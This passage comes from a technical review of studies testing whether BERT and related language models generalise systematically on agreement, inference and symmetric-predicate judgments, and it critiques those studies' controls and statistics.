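- The constructed version used the original sentences, which make sense but have a small vocabulary.
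- The Wikipedia version used real sentences with the same sequence of word categories, from text on which BERT had trained.
- The nonce version filled the template with random words of the right category, as in "The gift in the origins reflects". Any noun between subject and verb was an attractor.

BERT did well on the first two versions. On nonce sentences its accuracy depended on the template:

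| Position of the tested verb (bold) | Examples | BERT on nonce sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same clause as the subject, no attractor | The boy **laughs**; The boy smiles and **laughs**; The mouse (that) the cats **chase** runs | Slightly lower |
| Inside a reported clause | The boy knows the girls **play** | Clearly lower |
| After an attractor | The plate near the glasses **breaks**; The cat that chases the mice **runs**; The mouse (that) the cats chase **runs** | Close to chance |

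The brackets stand for two templates each, one with "that" and one without.

The reported clause was a special case. In "The prisons insist the surprise happens", a reader may at first take "the surprise" as the object of "insist". BERT did well again when Lasri and colleagues added "that" after the first verb, and also when they limited the first verb to a certain class. They concluded that BERT's handling of the structure depends partly on what it has learned about particular verbs.

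The attractor results are the strongest evidence for this view. BERT's accuracy fell close to chance when sentences had one attractor and unfamiliar word combinations, even on structures it handled well with sensible words. BERT was also often more accurate on the Wikipedia sentences than on the constructed ones, which Lasri and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. This evidence is weaker, because real sentences could be easier for other reasons.

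To find out which words mattered, Lasri and colleagues went back to the Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time. In sentences without an attractor, no single replacement reduced performance much. In sentences with one, replacing the subject had little effect, even though the subject determines the right answer. Replacing the attractor also had little effect in some templates. The largest drops came from replacing the tested verb or words close to it. In "The mouse the cats chase runs", for example, "chase" is next to "runs" but belongs to a different clause. A model that used only the structure would make the same choice between "runs" and "run" if "chase" were replaced with another plural verb.

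Averaging probably explains part of the difference between this finding and Goldberg's 83% on meaningless sentences, or the similar figure from Wei and colleagues. Those test sets mixed easy and hard structures, so good results on the easy ones could hide failures on the hard ones. Wei and colleagues also kept the original human-written sentences except for the subject and the verb, which left familiar material near the verb that BERT may depend on.

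### Familiar words in new structures

Lasri and colleagues kept the structures and changed the words, while Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) did nearly the reverse in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* Monotonicity determines when a word can be replaced with a more general or more specific one and the sentence will stay true. If some puppies ran, then some dogs ran, so "some" allows the more general word. If no cats ran, then no small cats ran, so "no" allows the more specific phrase. The rule is exact, and a program can generate as many examples as needed and check every answer by logical proof.

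The experiment used eight quantifiers, four like "some" and four like "no", and seven kinds of replacement, such as "dogs" for "animals" or "small dogs" for "dogs". In the hardest condition, the training examples showed one quantifier with all the replacements and one replacement with all the quantifiers. For instance, a model might train on these inferences:

- Some small dogs ran, so some dogs ran.
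- No animals ran, so no dogs ran.

The test then used new combinations, such as the inference from "No dogs ran" to "No small dogs ran". BERT got about 75% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on two more quantifiers, one of each type, with all the replacements, it got 100%. Like BERT's success on unseen subject–verb pairs, this is evidence against the crudest version of the view, that models only memorise.

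Yanaka and colleagues then added one adverb to the start of the test sentences, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran". The adverb doesn't affect whether the inference is valid, but BERT's accuracy dropped significantly. It also dropped when they started the sentences with a phrase such as "near the shore", and it dropped more when the structure differed more from that of the training sentences. Every training sentence had begun with its quantifier, so Yanaka and colleagues suspect that the models based their predictions largely on the beginning of the sentence.

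Embedded clauses produced an even sharper failure. "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran" contains two of them, one inside the other. BERT's accuracy, in per cent, by the number of embedded clauses in the test sentences:

| Training sentences had | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 100 | 100 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| None, one or two | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
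| Exactly two | 49.6 | 49.8 | 100 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

The first two rows are only moderately damaging. BERT partly handled one extra clause, though the results varied a lot between runs, and people would probably also struggle with a sentence that has four clauses inside one another. The last row is more damaging because BERT had perfect results on sentences with two embedded clauses, then did no better than chance on sentences as simple as "Some dogs ran". This is very close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of inferring that John went to the store from lists of different lengths, where it is hard to imagine a person who can follow the long version but not the short one.

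Similar failures occur in models that write sentences instead of labelling them. Chakraborty, Cheung and O'Donnell (2023), in *Systematic Generalization by Finetuning?*, fine-tuned the pretrained models BART and T5 to rearrange sentences, for example from "Michael passed the salt to the people across the table" to "Michael passed the people across the table the salt". To do this in general, a model has to move whole phrases, such as "the people across the table", as units.

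Chakraborty and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's output into the right sentence. For sentences of the form "It was Michael that passed the salt", BART's average distance was 2.7 when the verbs and the combination of task and sentence type were familiar from fine-tuning, and 14.9 when both were new. T5's rose from 3.0 to 8.3. A common error was to break up phrases such as "a plate of food". BART turned "It was a plate of food that John gave to the little boy" into "It was a plate that John gave to the little boy", dropping "of food" and changing nothing else. BART never transformed a sentence with such a phrase correctly. When the researchers shortened every noun phrase to its main word beforehand, so that BART no longer had to find where the phrase ended, it got 90.7% of these sentences right.

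### Human errors and word-based grammars

One reply is that people make mistakes like these too. The psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller give the example "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low". Speakers often prefer "are" to "is" here because the plural "forces" stands next to the verb. If people can know the rule and still make such mistakes, the same should be true of BERT.

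Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested this on the nine templates with 270 people, who chose the better of two sentences that differed only in the verb. People were also less accurate on meaningless sentences in nearly every template, so meaning affects how people handle subject-verb agreement. The templates that were hard for people tended to be hard for BERT. Across the templates, BERT's accuracy accounted for 61% of the variation in human accuracy on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones, though these figures rest on only nine templates.

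The reply is only partly successful, because BERT's errors differ from people's in size and kind. In sentences with an attractor, removing the meaning reduced BERT's accuracy more than people's. Even without an attractor, people had more trouble with complicated structures, such as a verb inside a relative clause, where BERT could rely on the neighbouring words. Lasri and colleagues suggest that BERT may depend more on local context, while people may need to take in the whole sentence.

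The reply fails more clearly on HANS. Crowd workers who passed simple control questions scored 76%, so HANS is not easy for people, but they did about equally well on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (75%) and pairs where it does not (77%). BERT averaged 98% on the first kind and 12% on the second. People who used the heuristics would have shown the same imbalance. Three linguists who were unfamiliar with the test scored 97%.

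Another reply is that a purely abstract grammar may be the wrong standard. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau point out that some linguists reject the idea of such a grammar. In construction grammar, a speaker's knowledge consists of patterns that range from fixed expressions to very general templates, and many of them are tied to particular words. On this view, a model with word-specific patterns would have the same kind of knowledge as a speaker, and it would be odd to require it to handle every template equally well with every word.

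This is a good reason not to equate learning English with learning rules that apply regardless of the particular words. But the errors are still errors, because English requires "reflects" in "The gift in the origins reflects", whatever theory explains how speakers know this. If BERT applies a pattern only when the surrounding words are familiar, the subject does not affect its predictions consistently across sentences, as English requires. Construction grammar may explain why this happens, but BERT's behaviour is still not systematic.

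### Shortcuts that the training data never ruled out

The most important reply is that the training data is at fault. If 89% of the relevant MNLI examples fit the lexical-overlap heuristic and simple tricks work on many of the rest, then a model that adopts the heuristic has learned a pattern that mostly holds in its training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen largely accept this. Goldberg had found that the pretrained BERT they used was good at agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, so they think it had the relevant information but MNLI's examples were not enough for it to learn how to apply that information to inference.

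When 30,000 examples like those in HANS were added to MNLI, making the training set about 8% larger, BERT did very well on HANS. Its MNLI score also rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT's design therefore does not force it to use the heuristics that HANS tests for.

The reply is weaker against the monotonicity results, because Yanaka and colleagues wrote their training data to cover every quantifier and every kind of replacement. But their data still didn't rule out the shortcut of judging by the first words. Probably no finite training set excludes every shortcut, so it matters which of the remaining rules a model tends to learn. Warstadt and Bowman found that BERT mostly learned the structural rule when their examples fit more than one rule. On MNLI it mostly relied on word overlap, even though some of the examples contradicted that rule. Training on MNLI may also make models worse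 at other tasks. When Yanaka and colleagues mixed MNLI into their training data, BERT's accuracy on sentences with one more embedded clause than it had trained on fell from 75.2% to 67.8%. The models tended to make mistakes when the second sentence followed from the first but added a phrase, as "No small cats ran" does after "No cats ran". Relying on word overlap would produce the same mistakes.

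Better data may also replace one shortcut with another. To check whether BERT had merely memorised the HANS templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining, each time leaving out six of the 30 sentence types and testing BERT on those six. Some of what it had learned carried over. BERT did well on new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", which differ in whether the rest of the sentence must be true. On a separate set of sentences that compared two things and used different vocabulary, BERT improved greatly on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones.

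Retraining also caused a new error with passive sentences. Before it, BERT had correctly accepted every inference like the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". McCoy and colleagues added no examples of this type, but they did add passives from which the second sentence does not follow. BERT then got 0% of the valid inferences right, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

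## The view that contextual models need explicit linguistic features

The third view is that a contextualised language model, despite its rich knowledge of context, needs to be told which properties of a sentence matter. Tanchip and colleagues proposed this in their study of symmetric predicates, for which "A R B" implies "B R A". This approach is more direct than teaching a rule through examples. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on examples of passive sentences with invalid conclusions, BERT began to reject valid conclusions too.

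"Meet" is symmetric in most uses, so if John met Mark, then Mark met John. "Kiss" is not, because Gab can kiss Anna without Anna kissing Gab, but "Anna and Gab kissed" describes a mutual act. People also judge "My sister met Meryl Streep" to be less symmetric than "John met Mark", though the two sentences share a verb and a structure. To predict such judgments, a model has to take account of the verb, the structure and the people involved.

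### Two explanations of human judgments

Tanchip and colleagues drew on two conflicting lines of psychological research on the word "similar". In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people gave different ratings to "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea", although the two statements are logically equivalent.

Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity* (1978), explained this by the things compared. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of properties that people associate with *a* and *b*, and let *f* measure how prominent a set of properties is. The similarity of *a* to *b* is then

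s(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only).

Shared properties raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it. Tversky and Gati assumed that people pay more attention to the subject of the sentence, *a*, so that α is larger than β. Subtracting the same formula for s(b, a) gives

s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B only) − f(A only)].

The difference is positive when *b* has the more prominent distinctive properties. A toy train is therefore more similar to a real train than a real train is to a toy train.

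To test this, Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20, but in opposite orders. The average rating was about 14.2 for the similarity of North Korea to China and 13.1 for that of China to North Korea. Over all pairs the difference averaged only 0.42 points, and Tversky and Gati called their effects relatively small.

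They also found that similarity judgements depend on the other options. Students ranked Sweden, Hungary and a third country by similarity to Austria. The share who put Hungary first was 15 percentage points higher when the third country was Norway than when it was Poland. Tversky and Gati argued that Norway makes people group the Nordic countries together, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

This second finding has not held up well. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested a simpler explanation, that Norway splits the vote. People who think a Nordic country is closest to Austria can now choose Norway or Sweden, so fewer choose Sweden even if nobody has changed their mind about Sweden and Hungary. In their replications, first choices shifted by 4.75 percentage points on average, compared with 11 in the original study of countries. When they used full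 rankings to rule out vote-splitting, no effect remained. The results on prominent countries do not have this problem.

Gleitman, Gleitman and colleagues (1996), in *Similar, and similar concepts*, attributed the asymmetry to sentence structure instead. They found it for 20 predicates that people consider symmetric, even "equal" and "identical", and also with invented nouns. People who read "The zup is similar to the rif" tended to judge the rif to be more important, more famous, older and bigger. Gleitman and Partee (2020), in *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates*, report preferences of 0.45 for importance and 0.38 for fame, on a scale from −1 (always the zup) to +1 (always the rif). Since the nouns had no meaning, the preference must come from their positions. The noun after the predicate serves as the reference point, much as the building does in "The bicycle is near the building". "North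 Korea and Red China are similar" puts both countries in the same position, and people interpret the similarity as mutual.

Sentence structure doesn't make every verb mutual, though. "John and Bill drowned" does not mean that they drowned each other. For Gleitman and colleagues, symmetry is a property of particular words, which the structure can bring out or obscure. Gleitman and Partee sort predicates by two questions:

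| Examples | Does "A R B" imply "B R A"? | Is "A and B R" mutual? |
|---|---|---|
| meet, match, marry | Always | Yes |
| kiss, hug, fight | Not always | Yes |
| love, hit, drown | Not always | No |
| outrank, contain | Never | No |

In the 1996 study, people also rated the symmetry of 40 predicates from 1 to 5. "Marry" scored 4.78, "meet" 4.00, "kiss" 2.89, "love" 2.44 and "drown" 1.28.

The two explanations are compatible in a sentence like "My sister met Meryl Streep". The structure provides a reference position, and readers know from general knowledge that a film star suits it better than somebody's sister. Gleitman and colleagues accepted that context matters here. Tanchip and colleagues concluded that a good model needs both kinds of information.

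### The symmetry dataset

Tanchip and colleagues collected 400 sentences from a large corpus of web text, ten for each of 40 verbs. Earlier research or a dictionary treats half of the verbs, such as "marry", "meet", "argue" and "chat", as symmetric. The other half includes "love", "drown", "chase" and "applaud". The list leaves out "kiss", "hug" and "fight", whose symmetry depends most clearly on the structure of the sentence. About half the sentences have the participants on either side of the verb, as in "Gab kissed Anna", and the rest have them on the same side.

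For each sentence, the researchers made a second version with the participants swapped. Crowd workers compared the two versions on a scale from 1 (same meaning) to 5 (not the same meaning). A low score therefore indicates symmetry, the reverse of the scale in the 1996 study. Each sentence received seven ratings, and the models had to predict their average. For the 22 verbs in both studies, the average ratings correlated at 0.83 with the 1996 ratings, once the scale was reversed.

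The swap has a weakness when "and" joins the participants. "John and Mary ate" means the same as "Mary and John ate", but it doesn't describe something they did to each other. A rating of 1 could therefore indicate either a mutual act or a list whose order doesn't matter. Some workers may have given such sentences a higher score because the instructions defined symmetry as everyone both giving and receiving at once, but workers were asked whether the two versions had the same meaning.

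### From a sentence to a score

Tanchip and colleagues coded 18 linguistic features for each sentence, mostly with automatic tools:

| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
| The verb | Transitive; followed by a preposition ("chat with"); present tense; active; after a modal such as "might"; negated; main verb of the sentence |
| The participants | Singular subject; singular object; conjoined subject ("A and B"); conjoined object; animate subject; subject and object alike in animacy; subject occurs with this verb more often than the object does |
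| The whole sentence | Participants on either side of the verb; reciprocal phrase such as "each other"; number of noun phrases; number of events |

The models differ in how they turn a sentence into a list of numbers, *h*. They all turn *h* into a score in the same way:

predicted score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

Σ (human score − predicted score)² + ½ Σ wₖ².

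The first part is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which discourages heavy dependence on a single number in *h*.

In the feature model, *h* is the row of 18 codes, so a reciprocal phrase changes the score by the same amount after "argue" as after "push". This makes the model systematic by design. But it has no code for the verb itself, so it receives nearly the same codes for "Gab met Anna" and "Gab kissed Anna", and can distinguish them only if the names differ in how often they occur with each verb. The model therefore captures Gleitman and colleagues' point about structure but not their point that symmetry belongs to particular words.

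The static models average the word2vec or GloVe vectors for all the words in the sentence, so they have information about the verb but not about word order.

For BERT, *h* is the final vector of the separator token. Tanchip and colleagues tried both training only the output weights, with BERT's parameters fixed, and fine-tuning the whole model.

The hybrid model is also BERT, trained in two stages. In the first stage, BERT receives a sentence and learns to predict its 18 feature codes. An output layer gives each feature *k* a probability *pₖ*, and the loss is

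−Σ yₖ log pₖ,

where *yₖ* is the correct code. As printed, this formula rewards BERT for predicting features that are present but does not penalise it for predicting ones that are absent. BERT could bring the loss to almost zero by predicting every feature for every sentence, so the researchers' code presumably included the usual second term for absent features. In the second stage, a linear output layer replaces the feature predictor, and the model learns to predict the human scores. The hybrid needs the codes only during training. When it scores a new sentence, it gets the same input as ordinary BERT.

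### Testing on verbs outside the training set

Ratings depend a lot on the verb. If nine of the ten "marry" sentences were in the training set, BERT could learn that "marry" sentences get low scores and do well on the tenth without using the sentence's structure. For each verb, Tanchip and colleagues therefore trained on the 390 sentences with other verbs and tested on the remaining ten. They also left those ten out of the hybrid's first stage.

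This stops the models from learning the score of the test verb directly, but BERT could still infer it from related verbs. "Chat", "converse" and "communicate" are all in the dataset, and BERT's vectors for them are probably similar. Removing whole groups of related verbs would be a stricter test. The feature model has little to gain from seeing the test verb or related verbs in training, since it cannot identify the verb.

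The table below shows the results on all 400 sentences. The third column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in human scores that the predictions can account for.

| Model | Correlation | Share of variation | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, word2vec | 0.32 | 10% | 1.87 |
| Static, GloVe | 0.33 | 11% | 1.85 |
| BERT without fine-tuning | 0.49 | 24% | 2.11 |
| Feature model | 0.66 | 44% | 1.15 |
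| BERT with fine-tuning | 0.79 | 62% | 0.87 |
| Hybrid | 0.90 | 81% | 0.37 |

The typical error (the square root of the MSE) was about 1.1 points for the feature model, 0.9 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.6 for the hybrid, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without fine-tuning, BERT ranked the sentences better than the static models did but had a higher MSE, so its scores were on the wrong scale.

The feature model did well for a model with only 18 weights and a constant, but it owed most of its success to one feature. Tanchip and colleagues shuffled the values of each feature among the sentences and measured how much worse the predictions became. Conjoined subjects had an importance of 0.41, followed by the number of noun phrases with 0.04 and reciprocal phrases with 0.03. Of the 18 features, 11 had no positive importance. A feature that occurs in few sentences can't score highly on this measure, so "each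 other" may still have a strong effect where it appears. The importance of conjoined subjects is a problem, though, because swapping the participants in these sentences changes almost nothing, so much of the model's accuracy could come from recognising lists.

### What the hybrid's advantage comes from

Tanchip and colleagues attribute the hybrid's low error to the combination of features and context. One possibility is that it merely pools two sets of predictions with different mistakes. A rough calculation makes this unlikely. Suppose that a researcher averaged the predictions of the feature model and fine-tuned BERT. If the errors of each average out to about zero and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the MSE of the average is

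¼ (1.15 + 0.87 + 2ρ √(1.15 × 0.87)) ≈ 0.51 + 0.5ρ.

This would be 0.51 if the two models' errors were unrelated, and higher if they tended to err in the same direction, as models of the same noisy ratings often do. The hybrid's 0.37 is better than either, so the first stage of training probably improved BERT itself.

It is less clear that the features were responsible, because the first stage also trained BERT on 390 sentences of the same kind as the test sentences. During this training, BERT learned to collect information about the whole sentence in the separator's vector, which it had not had to do before for symmetry or any similar task. The poor results without fine-tuning suggest that this vector needed such training. Since 390 examples are very few for a model with over 100 million parameters, almost any relevant training might have helped.

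A control with shuffled labels would distinguish between these explanations. The researcher would randomly reassign each sentence's row of 18 codes to another sentence, then run both stages as before. BERT would train on the same sentences for the same number of steps, and each feature would be equally common, but the codes would no longer describe the sentences. If the MSE stayed near 0.37, the content of the features would not matter, but if it returned to about 0.87, the features would account for the whole gain.

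Shuffling could also make BERT worse, because it can only predict random codes by memorising them. The features would then look more useful than they are. A second control could avoid this by using accurate labels that have little to do with symmetry, such as the 11 features without positive importance or sentence length. Another option is to continue training BERT on its original task, predicting hidden words, with the same sentences.

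Tanchip and colleagues report no control of this kind. Their error analysis, controlled subset and attention map compare the hybrid with ordinary BERT, so these comparisons don't rule out an effect of extra training either. They also report only one result for each model. Fine-tuned copies of BERT can differ considerably, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but chance seems unlikely to explain a fall from 0.87 to 0.37 across 40 rounds of training. The hybrid predicts these ratings better, but it is still unclear whether this is because it was given explicit information about conjoined subjects and reciprocal phrases.

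### Teaching negation and semantic roles

In *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci applied a similar method to question answering. They used CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short passages, and their models mostly answered by selecting words from the passage. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but was trained on ten times as much text.

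An automatic tagger marked which words in the training passages were under a negation. The models then learned to predict these marks along with the answers. In a separate experiment, they learned to predict semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The "before" models had the same set-up without the added linguistic training.

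| Added training | Questions | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Answer is under a negation | 69.7 | 79.7 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Negation | All | 76.9 | 77.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Semantic roles | Roles in a different order from the passage | 75.7 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Semantic roles | Roles in the same order | 79.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 |

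BERT's ten-point gain on negation is good evidence for the view. Unlike the hybrid's gain, it is concentrated on the questions that need the feature, and general practice would not explain that concentration. It also put BERT ahead of RoBERTa on these questions, so RoBERTa had learned less about negation from ten times more text than BERT learned from the labels.

The rest of the table is less favourable. Only 436 of the 7,983 test questions involve negation in this way. A gain of ten points on those should raise the overall score by 10 × 436 / 7,983 ≈ 0.5 points, but the overall score rose by only 0.1, so BERT must have become slightly worse at the other questions. Training on semantic roles helped when the question and the passage mention the participants in different orders, and hurt when the order is the same. BERT may have become less dependent on word order without learning to use the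 roles reliably. RoBERTa gained nothing from either kind of training, even though it too was much weaker on negation than on other questions.

The researchers also gave the models the linguistic labels as additional input, either alongside the words or at the output, but this brought no considerable improvement. How a model gets a feature apparently matters, and making it predict the feature, as Tanchip and colleagues did, was more effective here.

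Combining all the specialised versions of BERT, by using whichever was most confident about each question, raised the overall score to 79.2. This is a larger gain than any single feature produced, but combining several ordinary copies of BERT might also have raised the score.

### Building syntax into the model

Most recent work gives the model the structure of the whole sentence instead of a list of cues, and tests whether the model prefers grammatical sentences. This work therefore provides only indirect evidence about symmetry, but it has better controls.

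*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the attention operation. As the model reads a sentence, it predicts links between related words, such as a verb and its subject. For each earlier word, it records how many links the word has, how far it is from the current word along the links, and how deep it is in the structure they form. It converts these numbers into a vector and adds this to the earlier word's vector before computing the key. Attention can then favour a word that is close to the current word in the structure, even if many words come between them.

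They tested the models on six groups of grammatical phenomena. A plain model with 252 million parameters scored 72.1, and the best version with links scored 79.7. A larger plain model scored only 71.8, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. The gain depended heavily on the kind of structure. The best version used links based on meaning, while one with ordinary syntactic trees scored 72.3. On BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, the version that did best on the first test raised the score only from 75.1 to 75.7.

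Huang and colleagues also added the links to an already pretrained GPT-2, and its score on the six groups rose from 79.4 to 85.5. The same further training on newspaper text without the links raised the score to 84.6, so the further training accounted for 5.2 of the 6.1 points and the links for 0.9. The hybrid's advantage over BERT could have a similar explanation. With the links, GPT-2 also did slightly better on four language-understanding tasks, by about 0.3 to 1.2 points on the main measures.

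Some models must find a structure for each sentence without labels. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three such designs, and none was best on every measure. When they trained the same design again on the same data, it produced significantly different structures. This is a modest point in favour of explicit labels, which specify what the model should find. Without them, the structure such a model produces depends partly on chance.

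Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, ran the type of control that the symmetry study lacks. Their models train on text with labelled brackets around the phrases. "Cats chase mice" becomes "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)", where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. For one control they shuffled the brackets, which kept their number but destroyed the structure. For another they put meaningless filler tokens between the words, which gave the model extra steps of computation without any linguistic information. With 100 million parameters, the models scored:

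| Training text | BLiMP | Test suites for syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Words and brackets | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Words and shuffled brackets | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| Words and fillers | 70.9 | 75.1 |

On BLiMP, only the correct brackets helped, so the gain must come from the structure. On the test suites, shuffled brackets produced 6.8 points of the 11.6-point gain. Without the shuffled-bracket control, Wang and colleagues could have attributed all 11.6 points to syntax, more than twice its probable effect.

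They then trained models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text. Averaged over 11 tasks such as answering science questions, the better of two bracketed models scored 55.9% and the words-only model 53.2%. But a model with two fillers after each word scored 55.8%, so the advantage on these tasks may come from the additional computation. The brackets still helped with grammar, and neither filler model matched the better bracketed one. The gain over the words-only model was about two points on both tests, compared with about ten points on BLiMP for models with 100 million and 500 million parameters. The billion-parameter models also trained on far more text, from different sources, so the smaller gain could be due to the data as well as the size.

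## Whether a lower overall error shows that a linguistic cue has been learned

An overall error is an average over all the test sentences, and a particular cue may occur in only a few of them. Suppose that "each other" occurs in 20 of the 400 sentences in the symmetry dataset, and that BERT is off by two points on all 20. These misses would add 20 × 2² / 400 = 0.2 to its mean squared error. Fine-tuned BERT's error was 0.28 lower than the feature model's, so BERT could have failed on all 20 sentences and still had the lower overall error.

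Tanchip and colleagues therefore looked beyond the overall score. They examined the sentences that each model got badly wrong, then compared the models on a controlled subset in which groups of sentences share linguistic features. The feature model did better than BERT on this subset. This is consistent with BERT neglecting linguistic cues, but the way they chose the subset could have produced much of the result.

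### Where the models went wrong

Tanchip and colleagues counted a prediction as an error if it was more than one point away from the average human rating. The feature model made 142 errors on the 400 sentences, BERT 103 and the hybrid 35. The errors overlapped as follows:

| Models in error | Sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 205 |
| Feature model only | 75 |
| BERT only | 39 |
| Hybrid only | 8 |
| Feature model and BERT | 46 |
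| Feature model and hybrid | 9 |
| BERT and hybrid | 6 |
| All three | 12 |

BERT was correct on 52.8% of the sentences that the feature model got wrong, and the feature model was correct on 37.9% of those that BERT got wrong. Tanchip and colleagues concluded that the two models contain complementary information. This is partly true, but some sentences were hard for both models. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 142 × 103 / 400 ≈ 37 of them, and they shared 58.

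The hybrid got 46 of those 58 right. The two models had both got all 58 wrong, so the hybrid was doing more than choosing between their predictions.

The published examples give some idea of what went wrong. On this scale, 1 means that swapping the participants leaves the meaning unchanged.

| Sentence | People | Feature model | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king argued with the queen, scaring the royal advisors. | 2.3 | Within 1 point | 3.4 |
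| Some of the nuns and the girls could converse fluently in Latin … | 1.3 | Within 1 point | 2.6 |
| I applauded my best friend and she applauded me too. | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

For the sentence about the king and queen, Tanchip and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned historical ideas about gender and power, which outweighed the linguistic cues. This is a guess about a single sentence, and BERT missed the one-point limit by only 0.1. Replacing "the queen" with "another king" would be a simple check. If BERT still predicted about 3.4, gender would not be the reason.

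BERT's answer for the sentence about the nuns is not unreasonable, although it looks like a clearer case of a neglected cue. The sentence has a conjoined subject, which was the most important feature in the feature model, but people can speak fluent Latin without speaking it to each other. The human rating may be low only because "the nuns and the girls" is the same list as "the girls and the nuns".

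In the last sentence, "she applauded me too" makes the applause mutual. None of the 18 features records this, and the feature model can only count the events. The hybrid still got the sentence right. Tanchip and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that learning the features gave the hybrid some sense of reciprocity. Since the features don't describe this cue, the success fits at least as well with the other explanation of the hybrid's advantage, that an extra round of training improved BERT in general.

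### The controlled subset

Individual errors can't show whether BERT handles a cue unevenly, because the sentences differ in so many other ways. Tanchip and colleagues therefore selected sentences by three criteria:

- All sentences in a group have the same values for a certain set of linguistic features.
- The seven human ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation below 0.1.
- The model's prediction is within one point of the average human rating.

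This left 76 sentences in five groups. The first two columns below give the published errors. The third gives the error on the other 324 sentences, assuming the overall score used the same predictions for the 76. For BERT, it is (400 × 0.87 − 76 × 0.45) / 324 ≈ 0.97.

| Model | MSE, all 400 | MSE, controlled 76 | MSE, other 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature model | 1.15 | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| BERT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
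| Hybrid | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

On the controlled sentences, BERT's error fell by about half, but the feature model's fell by 84%, so the feature model was more accurate there. BERT's whole lead on the full dataset therefore comes from the other 324 sentences, where its squared errors add up to about 133 less than the feature model's. On the 76 controlled sentences, they add up to about 21 more.

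A lower overall error does not show that a model has learned a linguistic cue, because the model can still do worse than another on cases where a few linguistic features should decide the answer. It is harder to say whether BERT failed to learn those features, since that depends on which cases meet the three criteria.

### Only unanimous sentences

The limit of 0.1 on the standard deviation admits only sentences on which all seven raters agreed, because raters could only give whole numbers. If six of them choose 1 and the seventh chooses 2, the standard deviation is already √(6/49) ≈ 0.35. Rim and Choi (2024), who used the published dataset in *Empirical Study of Symmetrical Reasoning in Conversational Chatbots*, found that it includes the number of votes for each rating, so anyone can pick out the sentences with unanimous ratings.

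Unanimous items are useful because unanimity is about as close as ratings can get to an independent right answer. But limiting the test to them removes every graded case, including the king and queen example, which has an average rating of 2.3. People's judgments in graded cases often depend on who the participants are, and BERT's knowledge of context should help most there. Removing these cases puts the feature model at little disadvantage.

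Unanimous sentences also tend to be easier. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that language models' accuracy on inference tasks fell from about 90% to 50% as human agreement declined. BERT's error could therefore be expected to fall somewhat, regardless of what BERT had learned about the features.

It would be better to report the disputed sentences separately than to drop them. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) split the data by human agreement and, for the disputed part, compared the model's predictions with the whole distribution of human labels. The same comparison would help with symmetry, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. A sentence with four ratings of 1 and three of 5 averages 2.7, and so does a sentence with five ratings of 3 and two of 2. The first sentence probably has two readings, while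 the second has one reading that is somewhat symmetric.

### Selecting sentences by the size of the error

The third criterion is the most serious problem because it uses the models' errors to select sentences, then compares the models' errors on those same sentences. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis, which means selecting part of the data after the fact by a criterion related to the outcome.

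A rough calculation shows how much the criterion could matter. Assume that each model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the model's overall MSE as the variance. This predicts 140 errors of more than a point for the feature model, 113 for BERT and 40 for the hybrid, which is close to the actual 142, 103 and 35. Now throw out every prediction that is off by more than a point:

| Model | MSE, all 400 | Expected after this filter alone | Observed, controlled 76 |
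|---|---|---|---|
| Feature model | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The filter alone would eliminate BERT's lead, because it would remove more large errors from the feature model, but it would not put the feature model clearly ahead. If Tanchip and colleagues applied the filter to every model's predictions, the gap between 0.18 and 0.45 is evidence that BERT was less accurate on these sentences.

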